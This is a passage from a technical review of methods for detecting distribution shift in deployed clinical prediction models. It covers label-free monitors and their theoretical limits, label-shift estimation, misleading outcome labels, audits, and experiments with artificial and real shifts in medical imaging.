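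WATCH also has a version for teams that can accept an occasional false alarm. It guarantees an average time between false alarms and is based on the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which is related to CUSUM. Both versions need each patient's true outcome to compute a prediction error. With a 30-day outcome, the main martingale can't use a patient's data until 30 days after the prediction, and until then only the martingale that tracks inputs can respond.

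## What cannot be detected without fresh labels

In the blood-marker example of concept shift, a new treatment halved the risk for patients with a high marker, but the inputs and scores stayed exactly the same, so no test on them could have detected the change. A short proof shows that the same limit applies to every monitor that works without true outcomes.

### Why a pure concept shift is invisible

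Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the inputs of the patients seen since monitoring began, and let f be the model. A label-free monitor computes some statistic

T = t(X₁, …, Xₙ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ), D, U)

and raises an alarm when T crosses a limit. D is the development data, including its labels, and U is any randomness the monitor adds, such as the shuffling in a permutation test. The proof has four steps:

1. The model is fixed, so each score f(X) follows from the input X. T therefore depends only on the inputs, D and U.
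2. In a pure concept shift, p(y|x) changes but the inputs keep the same joint distribution. D and U do not change either.
3. T therefore has the same distribution as it would have had without the shift, for every n.
4. The probability of an alarm is the same with the shift as without it, which makes it exactly the false-alarm rate.

When the risk changes but the inputs don't, a test of the inputs can't detect the shift, however large it is or however many patients are monitored. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will go off in about 5 percent of weeks, whether a treatment cuts the risk from 30 to 15 percent or a new complication raises it to 90 percent. Any alarm that follows such a shift is a coincidence, and experiments with artificial shifts can test this.

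Tracking the model's explanations does not remove the need for fresh labels. Feng and colleagues discuss charts of variable importance, which show how much each input contributes to the model's scores. A rise in an input's average importance means that its values have moved into a range to which the model gives more weight, but the input may have become a worse predictor of the outcome. Dolin and colleagues' test for concept drift uses both inputs and true labels. They add that tests for covariate shift assume p(y|x) is unchanged, which teams typically cannot verify without testing it explicitly.

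The proof depends on three conditions. First, the whole distribution of the inputs must stay the same, including their combinations and their order in time. Real changes often change the inputs too. For example, a new treatment may appear in the medication list. Hourly rescoring of ward patients also provides indirect evidence of outcomes, since a patient who deteriorated overnight will have different blood pressure in the morning. Second, the monitor must have no other data, because an early proxy such as 5-day survival, or a count of how often doctors override the score, could reveal the shift. Third, the model must stay fixed, because the scores of a model retrained on recent outcomes contain information about those outcomes.

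A shift that changes very few inputs is hard to detect from the inputs alone. Suppose a new treatment alters the inputs of one patient in 10,000. Among 1,000 patients, the chance that it alters at least one record is about 10 percent. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate therefore raises an alarm at most 15 percent of the time, even if it detects every altered record.

### What an assumption about the shift buys

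When the inputs do change, a team can often work out what happened to the outcomes, provided it is willing to assume what kind of shift occurred. Take a model that flags patients as likely to deteriorate. In validation it flagged 80 percent of those who deteriorated (its sensitivity) and 10 percent of those who did not (its false-positive rate). With an outcome rate of 10 percent, it flagged

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.17

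of all patients. This month it flags 31 percent. Under label shift, the sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same as before, so the new outcome rate π must satisfy 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31. Solving this gives

π = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

The team has learned, without seeing a single outcome, that the outcome rate has tripled. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) credits this method of estimating label shift to Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018). The method is the estimation counterpart of black-box shift detection.

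The estimate is fairly precise for a good model. With 1,000 new patients, and assuming the validation figures are exact, the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 34 percent. For a model with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, the denominator shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, and the interval widens to about 26 percentage points on either side of the same outcome rate.

A laboratory may instead have introduced a test that reads high in healthy patients. If the outcome rate is still 10 percent and the false-positive rate has risen to about 0.26, the flagged share is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.256 × 0.90, which is also 0.31. Covariate shift could also explain the rise, if more patients are now of the kind the model flags but the risk within the flagged and unflagged groups has not changed.

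| Explanation | Share flagged | Outcome rate | Flags that are correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 17% | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| Label shift | 31% | 30% | 77% | 13% |
| Covariate shift | 31% | 16% | 47% | 18% |
| More false positives | 31% | 10% | 26% | 25% |

The alarm is the same in the last three rows, but the right response differs. A hospital facing a label shift needs more intensive care beds. One with a faulty test needs to fix the model's input, because three out of four flags are now wrong.

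Garg and colleagues prove more generally that someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new distribution of inputs perfectly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x). Suppose the data are consistent with a risk of either 60 or 40 percent for a kind of patient who makes up 20 percent of admissions. If a model predicts "no" for all these patients, its errors on them amount to 12 percent of all admissions in the first case and 8 percent in the second. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so the model's error rate cannot be calculated from them.

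So no single method works for every kind of shift. In one example from the paper, the inputs of patients with and without the outcome follow two overlapping bell curves, and the new inputs mix the same two curves in different proportions. Covariate shift and label shift both fit these inputs perfectly but imply different error rates for any classifier, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one shift must get it wrong under the other.

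The data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If the model above flagged only 7 percent of patients, the formula would give an outcome rate of −4 percent, which would refute label shift if there were enough patients. The full set of scores allows a stricter check, because under label shift their distribution must be a mixture of the old distributions for patients with and without the outcome. The bell-curve example would pass this check, but that would not establish that label shift had occurred.

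### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Several methods try to estimate accuracy without committing to a named type of shift. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses how sure the model is of each answer. For a classifier, the simplest measure of confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. ATC works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled data from before deployment and count its errors, say 120 in 1,000 cases.
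2. Find the confidence threshold below which exactly 120 of these cases fall, say 0.63.
3. Run the model on new, unlabelled cases and count how many fall below 0.63. If 180 in 1,000 do, the estimated error rate is 18 percent.

The method allows for some correct answers below the threshold. If 50 of the 120 cases there are correct, then 50 errors must lie above the threshold. The estimate is accurate on new data as long as the number of correct answers below the threshold still equals the number of errors above it.

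Garg and colleagues tested ATC mainly on image collections, and also on some online reviews and comments. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best variant's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the older methods were off by about 6. ATC did much worse when the classes stayed the same but the new images showed subtypes missing from training. On one collection of animal photographs, the average error was 4.2 points for familiar subtypes and 11.4 for new ones. On a collection of objects, it was 18.3 points for new subtypes.

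Learning from earlier shifts did not solve this problem. For the same animal photographs, Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of shifts in familiar subtypes to correct an older method based on average confidence. The correction reduced the method's error on new subtypes from 24 to 13 points, but uncorrected ATC still had a lower error. A hospital that tuned its monitor on last winter's influenza could face the same difficulty with a new virus.

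ATC is also limited for clinical risk models because it estimates accuracy, not calibration. If 10 percent of patients deteriorate, a model that always predicts "no" is 90 percent accurate but useless to doctors.

### Learning to predict the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. The method adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which needs true outcomes, by replacing the real errors with estimated ones. It can work even when the second model is quite inaccurate, because that model only has to separate the cases with the largest errors from the rest.

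Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose two cut-offs. One defines a large true error, and the other is the level of estimated error above which the monitor marks a case as suspect. They search over pairs of cut-offs, keep those for which at most 20 percent of suspect cases are false discoveries, and choose the pair that catches the most large errors.

Suppose 10 percent of the old cases had large errors, and the monitor marked 8 percent of all cases as suspect correctly and another 2 percent wrongly. After deployment, it marks 20 percent. If it still marks no more than 2 percent of all cases wrongly, at least 18 percent now have large errors. The actual test also subtracts margins for sampling error, using a confidence sequence so that the team can check it continuously.

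The method's guarantee on false alarms depends on the assumption in that example, that wrongly suspected cases make up no larger a share of patients than before. In their experiments, Amoukou and colleagues found that this held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point, which suggests that the monitor may tolerate small violations. Checking the assumption in a deployed system requires labels.

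The alarm has two versions. The cautious one compares the 18 percent with the old rate of large errors, 10 percent. The more sensitive one, which produced the main results, compares it with the 8 percent that the monitor used to catch. The sensitive version's guarantee covers only the large errors that the monitor catches. These can become more common even if the overall rate of large errors does not rise, for example when errors shift from cases the monitor misses to cases it catches.

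In the largest experiment, Amoukou and colleagues removed a subgroup from a model's training data and then gradually brought it back after deployment. They did this for more than 7,000 combinations of subgroup and random seed, using data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The monitor detected 83 percent of the harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracked the average estimated error detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same detector raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the 83 percent measures agreement with a labelled monitor.

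The results were weaker on US census data, where models trained on one state in 2014 had to predict incomes in other states and later years. The monitor detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, and only 2 percent of its alarms were false. One likely reason is that the first experiment removed subgroups only from the model's training data, so the error estimator could still learn from labelled examples of the patients or houses that later caused the harmful shifts. A hospital facing a new disease has no such examples. The relation between a person's characteristics and income may also differ between states, and the estimator cannot detect that kind of change.

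### Disagreement between plausible models

If several models fit the old data equally well but give different answers for new patients, the data provide little reason to trust any one of them there. This is the idea behind disagreement-based monitoring. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a version called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three stages:

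1. **Train.** The last layer of the neural network outputs a distribution over possible scores for each patient. The average gives the model's official prediction, and random draws from the distribution stand in for alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor takes a batch of held-out old patients, makes many sets of random draws, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the official predictions. It repeats this for many batches to find out which rates are normal.
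3. **Deploy.** The monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new patients, and raises an alarm if it is above, say, the 95th percentile of the old values.

Calibration and monitoring need no labels, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data on the system that runs the monitor. Detectron, an earlier method, does need the training data, because for every batch it trains a new classifier to agree with the model on that data and disagree with it on the new patients.

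Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on small batches from three datasets where the model was known to have deteriorated, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent. D3M detected the shift in lymph-node tissue slides from a new hospital 89 percent of the time with 10 images and 99 percent with 50. For heart-disease records from different hospitals, the detection rate was 38 percent with 10 patients, 25 percent with 20 and 69 percent with 50. The drop at 20 patients seems to be noise, since more data should not make detection worse and the standard deviations between runs were 19 to 33 points. On the same records, a classifier trained to tell old patients from new detected the shift 98 percent of the time with 50 patients.

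They also used records of general internal medicine admissions to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later six-month periods, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of patients from other age groups, accuracy clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. These results are encouraging, but the shift in patient age was an obvious change in the inputs.

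The theory assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Even under that assumption, disagreement is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the true relation is among the models under consideration, then after any harmful shift there is a well-fitting alternative that disagrees with the deployed model more on new patients than on the original ones. To show the converse, that such disagreement implies harm, they require the disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's original error rate and κ is a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between two models is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The condition can therefore hold only in the trivial case where κ and ε are both zero.

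Amoukou and colleagues illustrate the practical problem using the example of a model that classifies every patient correctly, both before and after the patients shift to one side of the training data. A second model can agree with it on the old patients and disagree on the new ones, which sets off an alarm even though the original model is still correct. In their comparison on health-survey data, Detectron detected 96 percent of harmful shifts with 2,000 new cases, but 61 percent of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40 percent, with 2 percent false alarms. Detectron also raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 runs on samples of 100 cases that contained no shift. This rate is so far above any usual significance level that the set-up of the comparison may be partly responsible.

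Monitoring disagreement can also miss harmful changes in the inputs. If the plausible alternatives already disagree with the model at least as much on old patients as on new ones, D3M's chance of detecting the change is only of the same order as its false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a more accurate base model, because fewer plausible alternatives will then disagree with it on old patients.

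### Labels that mislead

A monitor with access to outcomes can detect a concept shift, after the label delay, but only if the recorded outcomes still mean what they used to. Often someone has to look for an outcome before it enters the record. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have an infection, and a model flags 80 of them. Before the hospital switches on the alerts, staff test 60 percent of infected patients regardless of their scores. The records show 60 infections, of which the model flagged 48, or 80 percent. The alerts then prompt staff to test 90 percent of the flagged infected patients, but only 40 percent of the unflagged ones are tested. The records now show 80 infections, of which the model flagged 72. The model's sensitivity seems to have risen to 90 percent, and the infection rate seems to have risen by a third, although neither has changed.

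Software that extracts outcomes from notes or billing codes creates a similar problem. If 10 percent of patients have a condition, and the software recognises 90 percent of them but wrongly labels 2 percent of the others as having it, it reports a rate of 10.8 percent. If an update raises that 2 percent to 6 percent, the reported rate rises to 14.4 percent. A calibration monitor or a CUSUM chart would raise an alarm about the clinical model even though the error is in the labels.

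The hardest problem is the feedback loop described earlier, in which treatment prompted by a score prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives 200 patients a 30 percent risk of deterioration without extra treatment, so that 60 would deteriorate. Its alerts prompt treatment that prevents a third of these cases, leaving 40, so the observed rate is 20 percent and the calibration intercept is −0.54. The model appears to overestimate the risk, and the data resemble a concept shift.

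A team that trusted these figures might recalibrate the model to predict 20 percent. If the alert threshold is 25 percent, the alerts stop, and so does the treatment they prompted. The risk then goes back to 30 percent.

Treatment can also hide a real failure. If the patients' untreated risk rises from the 30 percent the model predicts to 45 percent, and treatment still prevents a third of cases, 30 percent deteriorate and the model appears accurate. The observed rate depends on both the untreated risk and the effect of treatment, so neither can be worked out from that rate alone. More outcomes of the same kind would only make the estimate of the observed rate more precise.

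### Audits, adjustment and withheld alerts

When outcomes are missing or wrongly recorded, a hospital can have clinicians establish what happened to a small random sample of patients. In the example where the flagged share rose to 31 percent, reviewing 50 randomly chosen flagged patients would distinguish the main explanations, which even a million unlabelled charts could not do. About 39 flags should be correct under label shift, 24 under covariate shift and 13 if false positives have increased, and random variation is only around 3 patients either way.

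Missed cases take more work to find. In the validation data, 2.4 percent of unflagged patients deteriorated. The hospital would need to review about 400 unflagged patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of this rate at the 5 percent significance level.

Dolin and colleagues suggest active labelling, in which the team chooses the cases whose labels would be most informative. The team then needs to record each patient's chance of selection and use it to weight the results. If reviewers examine 50 of 310 flagged patients and 50 of 690 unflagged ones, each reviewed patient stands for 6.2 flagged patients or 13.8 unflagged ones. Without these weights, flagged patients would count too much in the audit. Dolin and colleagues also recommend sequential looks, which let reviewers stop once the evidence is clear. Nguyen and colleagues mention a monitor called MLDemon that can periodically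 request true labels from experts, so a team can run an audit alongside a label-free alarm.

An audit can't shorten the wait for a 30-day outcome. It also can't show whether a successfully treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment, because the chart correctly records no deterioration. Causal adjustment is one way to estimate this, using data from untreated patients.

Suppose half of the 200 high-risk patients are frail. Without treatment, 40 percent of the frail patients and 20 percent of the others would deteriorate, an average of 30 percent. Doctors treat 80 of the 100 frail patients and 40 of the other 100. Among the 80 untreated patients, 8 frail ones and 12 others deteriorate, a rate of only 25 percent, because doctors left mostly the healthier patients untreated. The adjustment divides each untreated patient by the probability of going untreated, which is 0.2 for frail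 patients and 0.6 for the others:

(8 / 0.2 + 12 / 0.6) / 200 = (40 + 20) / 200 = 30 percent

This recovers the correct risk, but only because frailty is in the records. If doctors treat patients because they look ill and don't record that impression, the adjusted figure will be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that causal approaches to monitoring remain difficult because teams don't know the true causal graph, meaning which factors influence which. The calculation also needs some untreated patients in every group, so it fails if an alert always leads to treatment.

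Withholding a small random share of alerts avoids both problems. The model still scores every patient, but patients whose alerts are withheld receive the care they would have received without the model, so their outcomes show whether its predictions are still correct.

The drawback is that withholding alerts can harm patients. To estimate a 30 percent risk to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 320 patients without alerts. If it has 200 high-risk patients a month and withholds 10 percent of alerts, this takes 16 months. If the alerts prevent a third of deteriorations, about 32 of these patients will deteriorate because their alerts were withheld. Withholding alerts is easier to justify while their benefit is still uncertain, for example during a staged introduction in which some wards have to wait for them anyway.

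## Experiments with artificial shifts

Researchers who create a shift themselves can measure how often a detector raises an alarm, how many cases it needs to detect the shift, and how often it raises one when nothing has changed. If they also have the labels, they can measure whether the model got worse. Most of these experiments use images, because a researcher can blur or rotate an image without changing its true label.

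### How many images a detector needs

Rabanser and colleagues compared detectors on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They altered 10, 50 or 100 percent of the new images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, or by making adversarial changes, which are small changes computed to fool a classifier. They created label shifts by removing some or all images of one class. Each detector tested between 10 and 10,000 new images at a significance level of 5 percent. The table shows the share of these artificial shifts that five of the detectors found.

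| Detector | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on the model's chosen classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |

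Even the best detector missed about half of the shifts when given 100 images and a fifth of them when given 10,000. Detection rates varied widely with the type of shift and the share of images altered. Tests on the output probabilities detected moderate rotations and enlargements 67 percent of the time with 100 images, but detected the faintest noise only 10 percent of the time with 10,000. With 1,000 images, they detected 84 percent of the shifts that altered every image and 54 percent of those that altered one image in ten.

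A rough calculation explains the detection rates for the label shift. Each class makes up about 10 percent of the images, so removing a whole class opens a gap of about 10 percentage points between the old and new distributions of that class's probability. Removing half of the class opens a gap of 4.7 points, and removing a tenth opens one of 0.9. After a Bonferroni correction for ten classes, a test against 10,000 old images needs a gap of about 7.9 points to detect a shift with 500 new images, and 2.4 points with 10,000. It should therefore detect one of the three removals with 500 new images and two with 10,000. The measured detection rates were 33 and 70 percent. An average detection rate like this depends as much on the sizes of shift that the experimenters chose as on the detector.

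### The best detector depends on the shift

Rabanser's group expected tests on the model's outputs to work for label shift, where theory supports them, but was surprised by how well they worked for other shifts. One likely reason is that these tests need less correction for multiple testing. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so a test on a single pixel value must reach a p-value below 0.000016, while a test on one of ten output probabilities needs only 0.005. But compressing each image to 32 numbers by principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, gave no better results than raw pixels, so what the numbers represent must matter too. A trained classifier responds to the features that separate its classes, and most of the artificial shifts distorted those features. The classifier's confidence is also informative, since the test that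 used only its predicted classes did much worse.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found a different ranking. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina from hospitals in California and trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Their "new" data consisted entirely of one subgroup, such as images of only adequate quality, patients with other eye diseases, women, or members of one ethnic group. Each photograph could have come from the old data, so none looked out of place on its own.

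The best detector here was a classifier trained to tell old images from new. Trained on 500 old and 500 new images and tested on another 500 of each, it detected every shift towards adequate quality or other eye diseases. Tests on the grading model's outputs were as reliable for other eye diseases, probably because these diseases change the grades, but were weaker for most other shifts. MMD with a kernel learned by a neural network did particularly badly on image quality. Only the classifier detected a shift to women alone, and it needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79 percent of the time. A clinic that takes 50 images a day would collect the 1,000 new images for the quality shift in 20 days and the 30,500 for the sex shift in 20 months.

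The kind of shift explains much of the disagreement, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues found in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. They varied the frequency of disease, the proportion of women and the mix of scanners or sites in sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Output tests worked best when disease frequency changed, and tests on image features worked best when the mix of patients or scanners changed. On 1,000 chest X-rays, MMD on features from a network trained without labels always detected the changes in sex and scanner, but it detected a rise in pneumonia from 4 to 20 percent in only 65 percent of runs. The output tests detected the three shifts in an average of 60 percent of runs. Running both kinds of test together, with a correction for the extra test, raised the average to nearly 100 percent.

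Roschewitz and colleagues then tried to identify the type of shift without labels. Their procedure estimates the new frequency of disease, resamples the old images to match it, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the procedure reports a label shift. If it remains, the images have changed, and a second test on the outputs checks whether the frequency of disease has changed too. With 500 images, the procedure correctly identified label shifts 91 percent of the time, covariate shifts 87 percent of the time, and combined changes in sex and disease frequency 75 percent of the time. The procedure chooses from a short list that leaves out concept shift, so these results are consistent with the proof that unlabelled data cannot identify the type of shift in general. If a new scanner arrived together with a new treatment that changed the risks, the procedure could report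 only the change caused by the scanner.

### Control charts on a simulated stream

A detection rate for a fixed batch is a poor measure of detection delay. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) simulated 60 days of a radiology service that receives 100 images a day. The work came largely from the US Food and Drug Administration. A neural network turned each image into a list of features, and the monitor measured their similarity to the average features of the training images. The team charted the daily mean similarity.

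In one simulation, the service expected axial CT images (horizontal slices through the body). In the first month, up to 1 percent of the images were slices in another plane, and in the second month 3 to 5 percent were. A CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. A chart with limits at three standard deviations raised one on day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits because a few wrong images have little effect on an average of 100. In a similar test with chest X-rays, where the share of other image types rose to between 2 and 4 percent, CUSUM detected the change on the day it happened.

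Zamzmi and colleagues also applied the three-standard-deviation limits to individual images. For CT, this check caught 98.5 percent of the wrong slices and passed 88.4 percent of the right ones. On a day with 4 wrong slices among 100, it would flag about 4 wrong slices and 11 right ones. The CT network had trained on labelled examples of the wrong slices, which a hospital would not have for an unforeseen fault.

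The results were less clear when children's chest X-rays entered a stream of adult ones. CUSUM detected the change quickly, but it had already given false alarms. The researchers suggest that some older children's images resemble those of adults, but that would explain missed children better than early alarms. The adult images in the stream may instead have differed slightly from the training images, which would have given CUSUM a wrong baseline. These simulations show how quickly a shift can be detected, but none measured whether a diagnostic model's accuracy fell.

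### Detectable changes that do no harm

The retinal experiment does allow a comparison of detection with harm. Koch's group found that the grading model's sensitivity for referable disease (retinopathy severe enough to send the patient to a specialist) varied across ethnic groups, from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The lowest value is uncertain because it comes from 261 images, and the reported accuracy and specificity imply that only about 45 of them showed referable disease. But sensitivity was also low, at 0.54, among the 2,977 images from White patients.

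The next table compares the model's performance in five subgroups with the number of images that the classifier-based detector needed from the new site, counting both training and test images.

| New data contain only | Sensitivity (0.66 overall) | Accuracy over five grades (0.87 overall) | Images needed | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate-quality images | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1,000 | all |
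| Patients with other eye diseases | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1,000 | all |
| White patients | 0.54 | 0.90 | 600 | all |
| Latin American patients | 0.66 | 0.87 | 2,500 | nearly all |
| Women | 0.66 | 0.88 | 30,500 | 79% |

The number of images needed to detect a shift has little to do with patient safety. A shift to White patients would make the model miss 12 more of every 100 people with referable disease, even though its overall accuracy would rise. A shift to adequate-quality images is also easy to detect, but it leaves sensitivity unchanged and lowers accuracy by 3 points. Koch and colleagues say that a shift does not necessarily make the model worse, which they call an important limitation.

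Rabanser's group had found the same problem with photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They used views from 0 to 175 degrees as old data and those from 180 to 355 degrees as new data. The detectors found a clear shift, but the model recognised the objects just as well. The group reports that its check for harmful shifts needed true labels for only the most unusual 0.1% to 1% of images, though someone must supply those labels on demand.

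All of these comparisons depend on how a particular model happened to respond. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, instead constructed changes that cannot do harm. They used two public neural networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each network condenses an image into 1,024 numbers, its internal representation h, and a final linear layer turns these into outputs:

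z = Wh + b

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The outputs z are logits, the log-odds of each disease, which a fixed formula converts to probabilities.

The layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, so many changes to h cancel out. Suppose that h has only two numbers and that the single output is their sum. An image with h = (3, 1) has an output of 4. If someone adds 2 to the first number and subtracts 2 from the second, h becomes (5, −1) and the output is still 4. The directions in which h can move without affecting the outputs form the null space of W. To find one, the researchers took a direction v and subtracted the part that affects the outputs:

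v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. In the two-number example, v = (1, 0) gives v_null = (0.5, −0.5), and moving along v_null leaves the sum unchanged.

Badea and colleagues chose as v the direction in which the representations of ordinary images vary most. They added the resulting v_null, at three sizes, to the representation of every image. In the strictest version, this preserved all 18 outputs of each network to within 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, a rounding error. Two networks and three sizes gave six such changes.

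One monitor applied an approximate form of MMD to the 64 main components of the representation, and another applied it to five of the logits. The representation monitor alarmed on all six changes, while the output monitor alarmed on none because the changes were constructed to leave the outputs the same. These alarms show that a monitor can correctly detect a change in a network's internal state even when the network's predictions stay the same for every patient. On the representation monitor's scale, the changes were not unusually large, ranking between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the ordinary image alterations in the same experiment.

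Those alterations were of ten types, including brightness, contrast, blur, rotation and a blacked-out centre, each at three strengths. Across the 30 conditions and both networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the output monitor in 52 percent. On unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in one or two of 30 tests per network. In a typical condition, about 87 percent of the change in the representation (measured by squared distance) was in directions that could not affect the five logits.

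The output monitor can detect some shifts that the representation monitor misses. The researchers later repeated the experiment with two networks of different designs, making the smallest changes to the representation that would add a constant to all five logits. The representation monitor missed all six of these changes, including four that triggered the output monitor and made the predicted probabilities worse. It also cannot respond to a change that lies entirely outside the 64 components it tracks.

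### Signals that predict harm

Badea's group next asked whether the size of a signal could predict the amount of harm. Their main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so higher scores are worse. For example, if a model gives a patient a 20 percent risk of disease, the squared difference is 0.64 if the patient has the disease and 0.04 if not.

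For each signal, they fitted a simple formula that converted it into an expected rise in the Brier score. They fitted the formula on nine types of alteration in one network and tested it on the tenth type in the other. A baseline ignored the signal and always predicted the average harm from the nine types. The table divides each signal's error by the baseline's, so values below 1 mean the signal helped.

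| Signal | Error in predicting Brier harm | Error in predicting loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Change in mean logits | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Change in mean representation | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD on representation | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Change in mean pixel features | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The change in mean probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, partly because the Brier score is itself calculated from the probabilities. After correction for multiple comparisons, only this signal, the change in mean logits, and MMD on the probabilities beat both the first baseline and a second one based on the strength of the alteration. Neither representation signal beat both baselines, although the representation monitor had raised an alarm in nearly every condition.

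For loss of AUROC, the order was almost reversed. MMD on the representation had the lowest error, and the change in mean probabilities did worse than the baseline. The poor result for mean probabilities makes sense, because adding the same amount to every patient's logit changes the average probability and can make the Brier score much worse, but doesn't change how patients are ranked. MMD on the outputs did almost as well as MMD on the representation, and the researchers ran no significance tests on this comparison. For AUROC, comparing whole distributions may therefore matter more than using the network's internal representation.

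The team also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of network and condition. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 58 of the 60, so at least 20 of its alarms came when calibration had improved.

Badea's group also tried a simplified version of Amoukou and colleagues' method, which learns to predict the model's errors. It did no better than the baseline for Brier harm, but the group does not consider this a fair test because the error estimator explained less than 10 percent of the variation in errors.

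The study's protocol required an average AUROC of at least 0.75 across the five diseases, but the two original networks reached 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol did not specify what to do if both failed. The researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and dropped any claim about clinical use. The low scores do not affect the null-space result, which follows from algebra and holds for a network of any quality. The rankings of harm predictors are less certain, because a stronger model might lose accuracy in a different pattern.

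The two additional networks had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772, above the lower threshold of 0.70 set for the follow-up. The representation monitor again alarmed on all six null-space changes and the output monitor on none, and the change in mean probabilities again predicted Brier harm best. But this time the representation signals also beat the baseline, with error ratios of 0.54 and 0.59. The finding that these signals cannot predict a worse Brier score may therefore apply only to the first two networks.

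### How far planted shifts resemble real ones

Experiments with artificial shifts can measure a detector's power and separate detectable shifts from harmful ones more cleanly than hospital records can. But the 97 percent alarm rate in the chest X-ray study applies to 30 conditions that the researchers specified themselves. To use it as a forecast for a hospital, someone would need to know how often scanners drift in brightness, how often they blur, and how often changes occur that are not on the list. Badea's group describe their alterations as stress tests, not simulations of a particular hospital or device.

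Some artificial shifts are also far more abrupt than most changes in practice. In the main retinal experiments, a single subgroup replaced a mixed population all at once. When Koch's group only made low-quality images more common, detection rates fell, most of all for the learned kernel and the output tests. If a clinic's patients changed over several years, the signal in any one month would be much weaker.

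None of these experiments introduced a pure concept shift. Such a shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so label-free tests would raise alarms about as often as they did in the runs without a shift, which was in 3 to 7 percent of tests in the main chest X-ray experiment. Altered images also cannot reproduce failures in how a hospital routes scans or how staff use the results, which Badea's group notes are common in live radiology systems. Koch's group recommends testing these detectors on historical data from shifts that a deployed model encountered before relying on the detectors in a live system.

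## Detectors run over hospital records with a known change

Hospital archives span real changes, such as a new disease, a new laboratory test or a new set of diagnosis codes. In a replay, researchers feed old records to a detector in date order, as if they were just arriving, and check whether it raises an alarm after the change.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a group of three hospital sites in Mississauga, Ontario. The images date from January 2016 to December 2020, a period that includes the first wave of COVID-19. A neural network predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from each image.

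The team tracked the network's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, and ran three label-free detectors alongside it. All three used MMD, the kernel-based two-sample test. The first tested 512 numbers that a separate network extracted from each image, the second tested the model's 14 outputs (black-box shift detection), and the third tested both sets together. For the replay, the team compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, left a 30-day gap between the periods, and moved both forward through the archive.

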